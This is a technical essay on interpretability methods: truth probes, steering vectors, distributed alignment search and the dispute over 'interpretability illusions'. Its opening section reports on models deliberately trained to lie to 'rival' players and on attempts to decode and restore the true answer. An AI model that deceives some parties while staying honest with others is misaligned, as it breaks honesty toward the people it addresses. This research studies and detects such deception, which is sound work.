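Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it answered falsely on every rival trial. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials ranked a random rival trial with bit 1 above one with bit 0 only 0.6% of the time, so it was tracking the required answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on both kinds of trial ranked such pairs correctly 100% of the time, which shows the true bit was still decodable.

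Jayabahu then added the second probe's direction to the residual stream. At the tested layers, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical residual stream vector. But in a similarly trained Qwen2.5-14B, adding a vector 2.18 times the typical length at layer 32 made the model answer truthfully on 56.9% of the rival trials in which the bit was 1.

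Edits this large are hard to interpret. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original and 2.18 times as long, the result has a cosine similarity of only 0.42 with the original. Transformer layers rescale their input before using it, so the original information shrinks to about 42% of its usual strength. The answers may have changed because the model lost information about the rival and so told the truth, as it does to an ally. Adding a random vector of the same length would test this.

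A better unit of strength is the distance between the two class averages, such as 2G in the formula for truth. If an edit much smaller than this distance has no effect, it may have been too weak. If only a much larger edit has an effect, it may work through a mechanism that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs. The most informative results come from edits close to this distance, and testing a few strengths on either side shows whether the effect grows steadily or appears suddenly.

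In this game, a model that has learned to give rivals the opposite of the bit should still do so after the edit changes the bit. The table shows the expected answer on a rival trial whose actual bit is 1.

| Push | Later layers still give the opposite of the bit | The push acts directly on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (false) | 0 (false) |
| Towards bit 1 | 0 (false) | 1 (truthful) |
| Towards bit 0 | 1 (truthful) | 0 (false) |

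If a positive push points towards bit 1, as the probe's labels suggest, the result for Qwen matches the last column. The push didn't give the model a different bit to lie about. It may have biased the model towards answering 1, or strengthened a direct route from the true bit to the answer until that route outweighed the learned lie. Jayabahu notes that the experiment can't distinguish a bias from use of the bit, because every trial received the same push. Pushing each trial towards the opposite of its own bit would show whether later layers still compute the lie from this direction.

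The near-zero result for Gemma is also partly due to how the test counts answers. The model gave no truthful answers to rivals before the edit, so the count could not fall even if the edit made false answers more likely (a floor effect). The count would also stay at zero if the edit made a truthful answer hundreds of times more likely but still less likely than the false one.

Results from a version of Gemma that was only instructed to deceive rivals show how much a floor effect can hide. The model sometimes told rivals the truth when the bit was 1, so edits could raise or lower its score. Editing at layer 32 along the direction from both kinds of trial moved the share of true answers between 36.5% and 52.4%. The direction from ally trials moved it between 16.1% and 92.9%, although it was the worse probe for truth. This makes sense if the ally direction contains more of the answer itself,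 which is closer to the output. When the bit was 0, the model never told rivals the truth, and edits along the direction from both kinds of trial didn't change that.

These pushes didn't reverse the trained Gemma model's answers, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the model uses the direction to produce them. Recording the log odds of a truthful answer would remove the floor, and pushing towards the opposite bit would test the right prediction.

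### Removing a direction from true statements

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) got much larger effects. They asked five Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical symbols and kinds of animals. They used gradient descent to search for a direction that would turn "No" into "Yes" when added to false statements and "Yes" into "No" when projected out of true ones. The search also penalized changes to the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

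They then looked for sets of two to five perpendicular directions such that any mixture with positive weights would also work. These mixtures form a cone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong after a direction was projected out. For the larger sets, this is an average over random mixtures.

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
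| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The edits changed the models' responses to unrelated instructions only slightly, with an average KL divergence between 0.026 and 0.045 in the four models reported, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

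Yu and colleagues' definition of a truth direction also requires its effect to grow steadily as its strength increases. They don't report results for a series of strengths, so the table supports only the claim about removal. They also don't compare the directions with random ones.

Turning every "Yes" into "No" is a surprising result of removing a direction. Projecting out G sets its multiple to 0, halfway between true and false, so the model should give true and false statements the same answer, whichever it favours by default. If the default is "No", all the true statements will switch, but the same would happen if the direction represented the answer "Yes" rather than truth. Random letter codes like Jayabahu's would separate truth from the answer word. Yu and colleagues found little difference when they replaced "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false", but the correct answer to a true statement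 was still always the positive word.

All the statements were affirmative, so G + P would have worked as well as G. Negated statements would distinguish G from G + P. A true negated statement has a coefficient of +1 on G and −1 on P, so if G and P are perpendicular and equally long, its coordinate along G + P is already 0. Projecting out G + P would then change nothing, and the model should still answer "Yes". If the model reads only G, projecting out G should affect affirmative and negated statements equally.

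Yu and colleagues conclude that truth occupies several dimensions, partly because most of their directions have almost no similarity to the mean difference between true and false statements. In Gemma-2-9B, the first direction in each set had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the mean difference, and the others had similarities of around 0.000000001. Random directions would typically reach about 0.01, so the others' similarities are far too small to be a coincidence. The search procedure probably kept those other directions perpendicular to the mean difference, in which case their low similarity is not evidence about how the model represents truth.

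Notably, directions with no component along the mean difference can still reverse the answers. But the search selected them for this effect, and a direction that acts through a dormant pathway would have met that criterion just as well as one that carries truth in ordinary runs.

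## Directions trained to produce the effect they are meant to reveal

Yu and colleagues searched for directions by their effect on a model's answers. The best-known method of this kind is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Emneby and colleagues used to edit birth years. DAS trains a direction using the output that each edit produces, whereas a probe is trained only on activations and labels. This makes DAS good at finding edits that work, but it also makes their success weaker evidence about what the network does in ordinary runs.

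### How distributed alignment search works

DAS starts from a guess about the network's algorithm, written as a small program with at least one intermediate variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the four steps of the training.

1. Take two inputs, a base and a source. Use the program to work out what the base's output would be if the variable had its value from the source and everything else stayed the same. This is the target output.
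2. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each activation vector by a matrix W. A few of the resulting coordinates should hold the variable.
3. Replace those coordinates in the base's vector with the source's, undo the multiplication and let the run continue.
4. Adjust W by gradient descent to lower the loss, −log P(target output). The network's own weights stay fixed.

With a single direction, step 3 is the same as the basic copying edit. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the edited network gives the target output.

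The variable's definition affects DAS only through the target outputs. Suppose it is black's turn in the source game of Othello and white's turn in the base game, and a certain disc is black in the source game. If the program's variable is colour, the disc should be black after the copy and so belong to the opponent. If it is ownership, the disc should belong to the player to move and so be white. These two boards usually have different legal moves, so DAS could help decide between the two definitions without a probe, provided the training pairs mix both players' turns.

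### An effect from two parts that have none

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that copying along a learned direction can produce the right output through a dormant pathway. In the simplest case, which has two coordinates, the base activation is (0, 0), the source activation is (1, 0), and the output is the second coordinate.

| What the edit copies | Edited activation | Output |
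|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The first coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The coordinate along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (½, ½) | ½ |

The first coordinate differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The second affects the output but is the same for both inputs. The source's coordinate along the diagonal exceeds the base's by 1/√2, entirely because of the first coordinate. The edit adds this difference along the diagonal, which puts half a unit in the second coordinate, which is zero for ordinary inputs. A method that rewards a change in output will therefore select the diagonal over either coordinate alone.

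An edit along such a direction can even produce exactly the right output. Makelov and colleagues built a toy network that turns an input x into the hidden activations (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second plus the third. The output always equals x, and only the third activation carries x to the output. Copying the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the correct counterfactual output, although the third activation is still 1.

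### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model should predict "Mary", the indirect object, not "John". Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to find and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

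Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in the hidden activations of this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. The base and source sentences differed only in the order of the two names, and the copy was meant to make the model answer with the repeated name. The table shows how much the model's preference for the correct name fell, as a percentage of the original preference. On average, the model has no preference at 100% and favours the wrong name above 100%.

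| What the edit copies | Fall in preference | Answers that switch to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that the output matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
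| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Editing along the learned MLP direction removed nearly half of the preference, but copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened it. The output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. Much of the learned direction lay in those dimensions, and most of the effect disappeared when that part was removed. As in the two-coordinate example, one part of the direction detects the difference between the inputs and another changes the output.

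The test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences, so the direction's effect was not limited to the examples it was trained on. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which contain no learned information about the order of names, and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

They expect such directions in almost any MLP that lies between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it. The MLP receives the feature as part of its input, so some of its hidden activations will vary with the feature, including in dimensions that the output matrix maps to zero. The output matrix can also write along nearly any direction in the stream, including the one that the later component reads. DAS can therefore find such a direction by combining a hidden dimension that varies with the feature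 but has no effect on the output with one that affects the later component.

The residual stream direction passed the same test. Removing the part that the name-copying heads ignore barely changed its effect. Its cosine similarity with the direction those heads were most sensitive to was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend training directions in the residual stream, where a signal can't bypass the edit at that position, and checking them with more than the change in output.

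### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a faithful direction will usually have a part that the next weight matrix maps to zero, because the inputs determine how activations vary, and this variation need not stay within the dimensions that affect that matrix's output. So finding such a part, or finding that the effect weakens when it is removed, doesn't show that a direction is spurious.

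They demonstrate this on the toy network's third activation, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine route. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Copying with only the second vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction loses 80% of its effect.

However, that calculation uses the shortened vector without rescaling it, whereas Makelov and colleagues copy along the line it spans, which is equivalent to rescaling the vector to length one. In the toy network, rescaling makes the loss smaller, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss even larger.

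| Direction | Output after copying along it | Using only the part the output reads, not rescaled | The same part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the ordinary route | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the dormant pathway | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions pass the test with rescaling and fail without it, and the ordinary route fails more badly. The test therefore can't distinguish the two routes in this network, which is a different form of the objection. This is because the output depends on only one direction, so the part that affects it always lies along the same line. GPT-2's output matrix reads 768 dimensions, so the test could be more informative there.

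Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 effect is too weak to explain anything. The learned MLP direction switched 4.2% of the answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses half of its preference for that name but still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. Several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it can't switch the answer alone.

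Wu and colleagues' reply is strongest on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Because each direction was trained on one pair and not tested on new examples, training could produce a direction that returns the source's answer whatever the question. Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse such a design.

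The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They would treat a well-supported case of the effect as "evidence of latent causal structure", and Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP might contain two signals about name order that cancel out. But whether its signals cancel or it has none, the MLP as a whole passes on no signal that favours the repeated name. The learned direction therefore shows how someone could change the model's answer, but it doesn't show how the model normally reaches that answer.

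### When a part has more effect than the whole

Even the residual stream direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how part of an activation can outdo the whole. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which measures how fast the score rises along each coordinate. Copying along a unit direction d moves the activation by (d·Δ)d. If the score is close to linear over that distance, the effect is

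effect of d = (w·d)(d·Δ) = dᵀMd

where M is the matrix ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ), averaged over pairs of inputs. One factor measures whether the output responds to d, and the other whether the inputs differ along d.

For a set of perpendicular directions that spans the space, these effects add up to the effect of copying everything, w·Δ. Copying along only some of the directions can therefore have a larger effect than copying everything only if the remaining directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign. In an example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the output is the sum of the two coordinates.

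| Direction copied | Movement of the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0), along which the inputs differ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71), which the output reads | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (0.92, 0.38), halfway between those two | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| (−0.38, 0.92), perpendicular to the halfway direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The direction (1, 0) isolates the variable perfectly and has an effect of 1. The halfway direction transfers only 0.854 of the real difference, but it also raises the second coordinate by 0.354, although the inputs never differ in that coordinate. Because of this increase, which is absent from the source run, the halfway direction has the largest effect of any direction. A loss that keeps falling as the effect grows will therefore select it.

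If all pairs share one reading direction at an angle θ to the average difference between the inputs, the best direction exceeds the whole by a factor of

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45° this factor is 1.207. At 90° copying everything has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction still has an effect, as in the dormant-pathway example. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° at the last layer in tasks with two possible answers, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

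### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and on 90 tasks, including grammatical agreement, sentiment and the name task. They began with the last layer's output at the final token. The model's answer depends only on this vector, so copying the whole vector has the same effect as switching the input, which they call the total effect.

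When DAS was trained with its usual cross-entropy loss, its effect exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Among the combinations where some direction could clearly exceed the total effect, the median DAS effect for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. When DAS was trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that penalises both overshooting and undershooting the total effect, its effect was a median of 3.0% away from the total effect. The network and the data were the same, so the change of objective accounts for nearly all of the excess.

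Testing on held-out examples didn't remove the excess effect. In the name task with two names, the effects of directions found by cross-entropy DAS still exceeded the total effect on new templates in all 13 cases. New examples can show whether a direction is fitted to particular names, but they don't rule out one that pushes the output equally well for every name. But the excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences.

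Another possible explanation was that the sentences differed in a second feature that worked against the intended one, so copying everything understated the variable's effect. In some agreement tasks, for instance, the noun itself changed as well as its number, from "senators" to "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that changed only the number, and the excess was about as large as before.

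They also compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 places inside six smaller models, where a place is one part of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant effect, even when they also copied one other part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

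In one example, the model has to complete a positive movie review with "great" or "terrible". Copying the whole layer-10 activation at the verb from a negative review produced 9% of the total effect, while copying only its component along the DAS direction produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention patterns at their values from the unedited run, the DAS effect also fell to 9%. The DAS edit had made the final word attend more strongly to the verb, which copying the whole activation did not do. Across all the places they patched, fixing attention removed 58% of the DAS effect in excess of that from copying the whole activation.

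Inside the network, directions trained with a squared error still overshot when the target was the total effect, because most places normally carry only part of that effect. When the target was the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, the trained directions came close to it. Directions that were not trained for effect behaved similarly. Summed over all places outside the name task, the difference between class averages had 88% of the effect of whole-state patching, the average gradient had 93%, and the direction halfway between them had 211%. So the excess comes from the choice of direction, and training is an efficient way to find such a direction.

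### Whole-state patching as a reference

Whole-state patching involves no training and copies the full state from the source run at the chosen location, so the network itself produces the resulting effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting this effect beside every learned one.

1. Copy the whole activation at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and keep the larger contribution.
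2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the chosen direction and don't count it as stronger evidence about the network.
3. If the reference shows no effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the edit with later attention patterns fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

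In CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by the size of their effects, DAS's published scores are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the comparison in six models and found that practically all of DAS's lead was excess. Scoring methods by the share of answers they switch can hide this excess, because two edits that switch every answer get the same score even if one pushes the model further.

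Passing the check shows that an effect is no larger than the network's own, but it doesn't show that the direction is the right one, because whole-state patching can't identify which variable matters. The reference can be too low if the network combines information from three or more parts of the sentence, or too high if mixing two runs disturbs the model. In one model, copying two words of a movie review had about 120% of the total effect. The formula dᵀMd is only an approximation. It worked well at the last layer in models that don't cap their output scores, but inside the network DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places, mostly through attention. The comparison with whole-state patching uses two measured effects, so it doesn't depend on the formula.

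### What nonlinear maps can align

DAS normally uses a linear map between activations and the program's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, a sufficiently flexible invertible map can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The main further assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations, and that every output can result from some activation at each layer.

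These two assumptions help explain the result. If the activations identify the input, the map can recover the input, run the algorithm itself and return an activation that leads to the desired output. The edited network's output then matches the algorithm's perfectly, even if the network never computed the algorithm's variable.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the name task, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in a fully trained model. In a smaller network for comparing pairs of inputs, nonlinear maps exceeded 80% before the network had learned anything.

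The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe that map as an extreme form of overfitting and say that the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find one that works on new inputs. But they scored their trained maps on held-out examples, so the problem also arises in practice. Requiring a linear map would rule out most of this hidden computation, but a network may store some variables nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Even a linear map doesn't prevent the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, because a single direction can produce it.

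This objection applies less to Li and colleagues' nonlinear edits of Othello-GPT, because neither their probes nor their edits used the network's predicted moves.

### Activations that no input produces

Copying can combine coordinates that never occur together. Grant and colleagues show this with activations that fill a circle of radius r. Copying the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 times as far from the centre as the farthest real activation. They prove that exhaustively copying coordinates will eventually produce activations outside the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes.

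They also found that in language models, edits along a difference of averages, reconstructions by sparse autoencoders and edits by a version of DAS all produced activations that differed from ordinary ones more than one set of ordinary activations differs from another. The problem can therefore affect even a direction that comes only from labels.

An edit that moves activations outside their normal range is often harmless. Later layers may be unaffected by the unusual part, or they may depend only on the sign of a coordinate, so −3 has the same effect as −1. Grant and colleagues distinguish two harmful cases. In one, the edit activates a hidden pathway that gives the expected output, so a wrong explanation appears to succeed. In the other, the edit changes behavior in ways that the test inputs don't reveal.

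Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the training loss that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this term made the edited activations more natural without making the edits less accurate. In small synthetic tasks, a version that applied only to the relevant directions improved edits on unfamiliar inputs. They call this an initial step. In the two-coordinate example, the term would penalize the diagonal, because no input raises the second coordinate. However, it also penalizes harmless departures from natural activations.

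Checking that an edit is small does not rule out that it activates a hidden pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that copying along one direction can activate such a pathway, even though it never moves an activation further than copying the whole activation would.

### Directions that come from labels alone

Fitting a probe or taking a difference of averages doesn't use the network's output, so neither method can select a direction for its effect on the output. In the two-coordinate example, the average difference between the inputs is (1, 0), and copying or adding it leaves the output unchanged, which is the correct result. More generally, adding the full difference D between two class averages only reproduces the average change from one class to the other. D may include other features that correlate with the label, but those features also differ between the classes in ordinary runs.

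Probe weights are less safe than averages, particularly if the edit adds a vector instead of copying a coordinate. Suppose the first coordinate is noisy and averages 0 in one class and 1 in the other, while the second is always exactly 0 or 0.001, depending on the class. The output again depends only on the second. A least-squares probe with no penalty on its weights will use only the second coordinate, because it predicts the label perfectly. Copying along that direction changes the output by 0.001, the full difference between classes in ordinary runs. Adding one unit along it changes the output by 1. This large effect comes from the size of the edit, although the direction was fitted only to the labels.

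Penalising large weights reduces this risk. Scaling the edit by the distance between the class averages, as Marks and Tegmark did, also reduces it, and in this example would limit the push to 0.001.

### Settings chosen because the edit worked

The protection weakens when researchers use the edit's results to choose its strength. Adding 3D instead of D roughly triples the effect as long as the network responds linearly, but the larger effect is no more evidence about ordinary runs. Karvonen's highest rate of legal chess moves and Lee and colleagues' Othello results both depend on strengths tuned in this way for each position. Tuning can't create an effect if no later part of the network uses the direction, but it can make a weak pathway look important if the chosen strength is large enough.

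Fixing the strength in advance, at the ordinary distance between the classes, avoids this. If the strength must be tuned, it makes more sense to match the effect of whole-state patching than to maximize the effect. Agreement with whole-state patching then no longer counts as evidence, because the tuning produced it.

Choosing the layer by its results adds a risk that an edit will pass the test by luck. With 32 layers and 10 strengths, there are 320 settings. If each had an independent 1% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 96% of the time. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%. Using separate examples to choose the setting and to test it removes most of this risk. A random direction is a fair comparison only if the same search over layers and strengths is run for it.

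Testing on new examples won't correct a bias toward layers where later parts of the network respond strongly to an unusual push. Whole-state patching can guide the choice of layers instead, because it doesn't need the learned direction to find the layers that normally carry the information. Marks and Tegmark used it to locate the activations they edited, but in the 70B model it didn't pick out the edited group for the statements used in the test. However, they patched one layer and position at a time, whereas they edited the whole group together. Patching the whole group at once would show how much of the effect the model normally produces there.

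The same reference is available for some Othello edits. If legal play can reach the edited board, a researcher can find a game that ends in that position, with the same player to move, and copy its whole activation at the latest move. The errors the network makes after this copy would serve as the reference. Edits to unreachable boards can't have this reference because no legal game produces those boards.

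A researcher can also choose the target variable by how well edits along it work. Nanda chose the labels "mine" and "yours" before he had edited along them, so the edits were a new test of that definition. If he had tried 20 definitions and kept the one whose edits worked best, the same success would have been weaker evidence. Choosing among 20 definitions gives much less freedom than training a direction with 512 coordinates, but both select for the effect.

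A definition chosen this way needs a test on predictions that were not used to choose it. For example, if a researcher selects an ownership direction using only positions with black to move, positions with white to move can provide that test. A direction that merely pushes the predictions towards moves that suit a black disc would fail.
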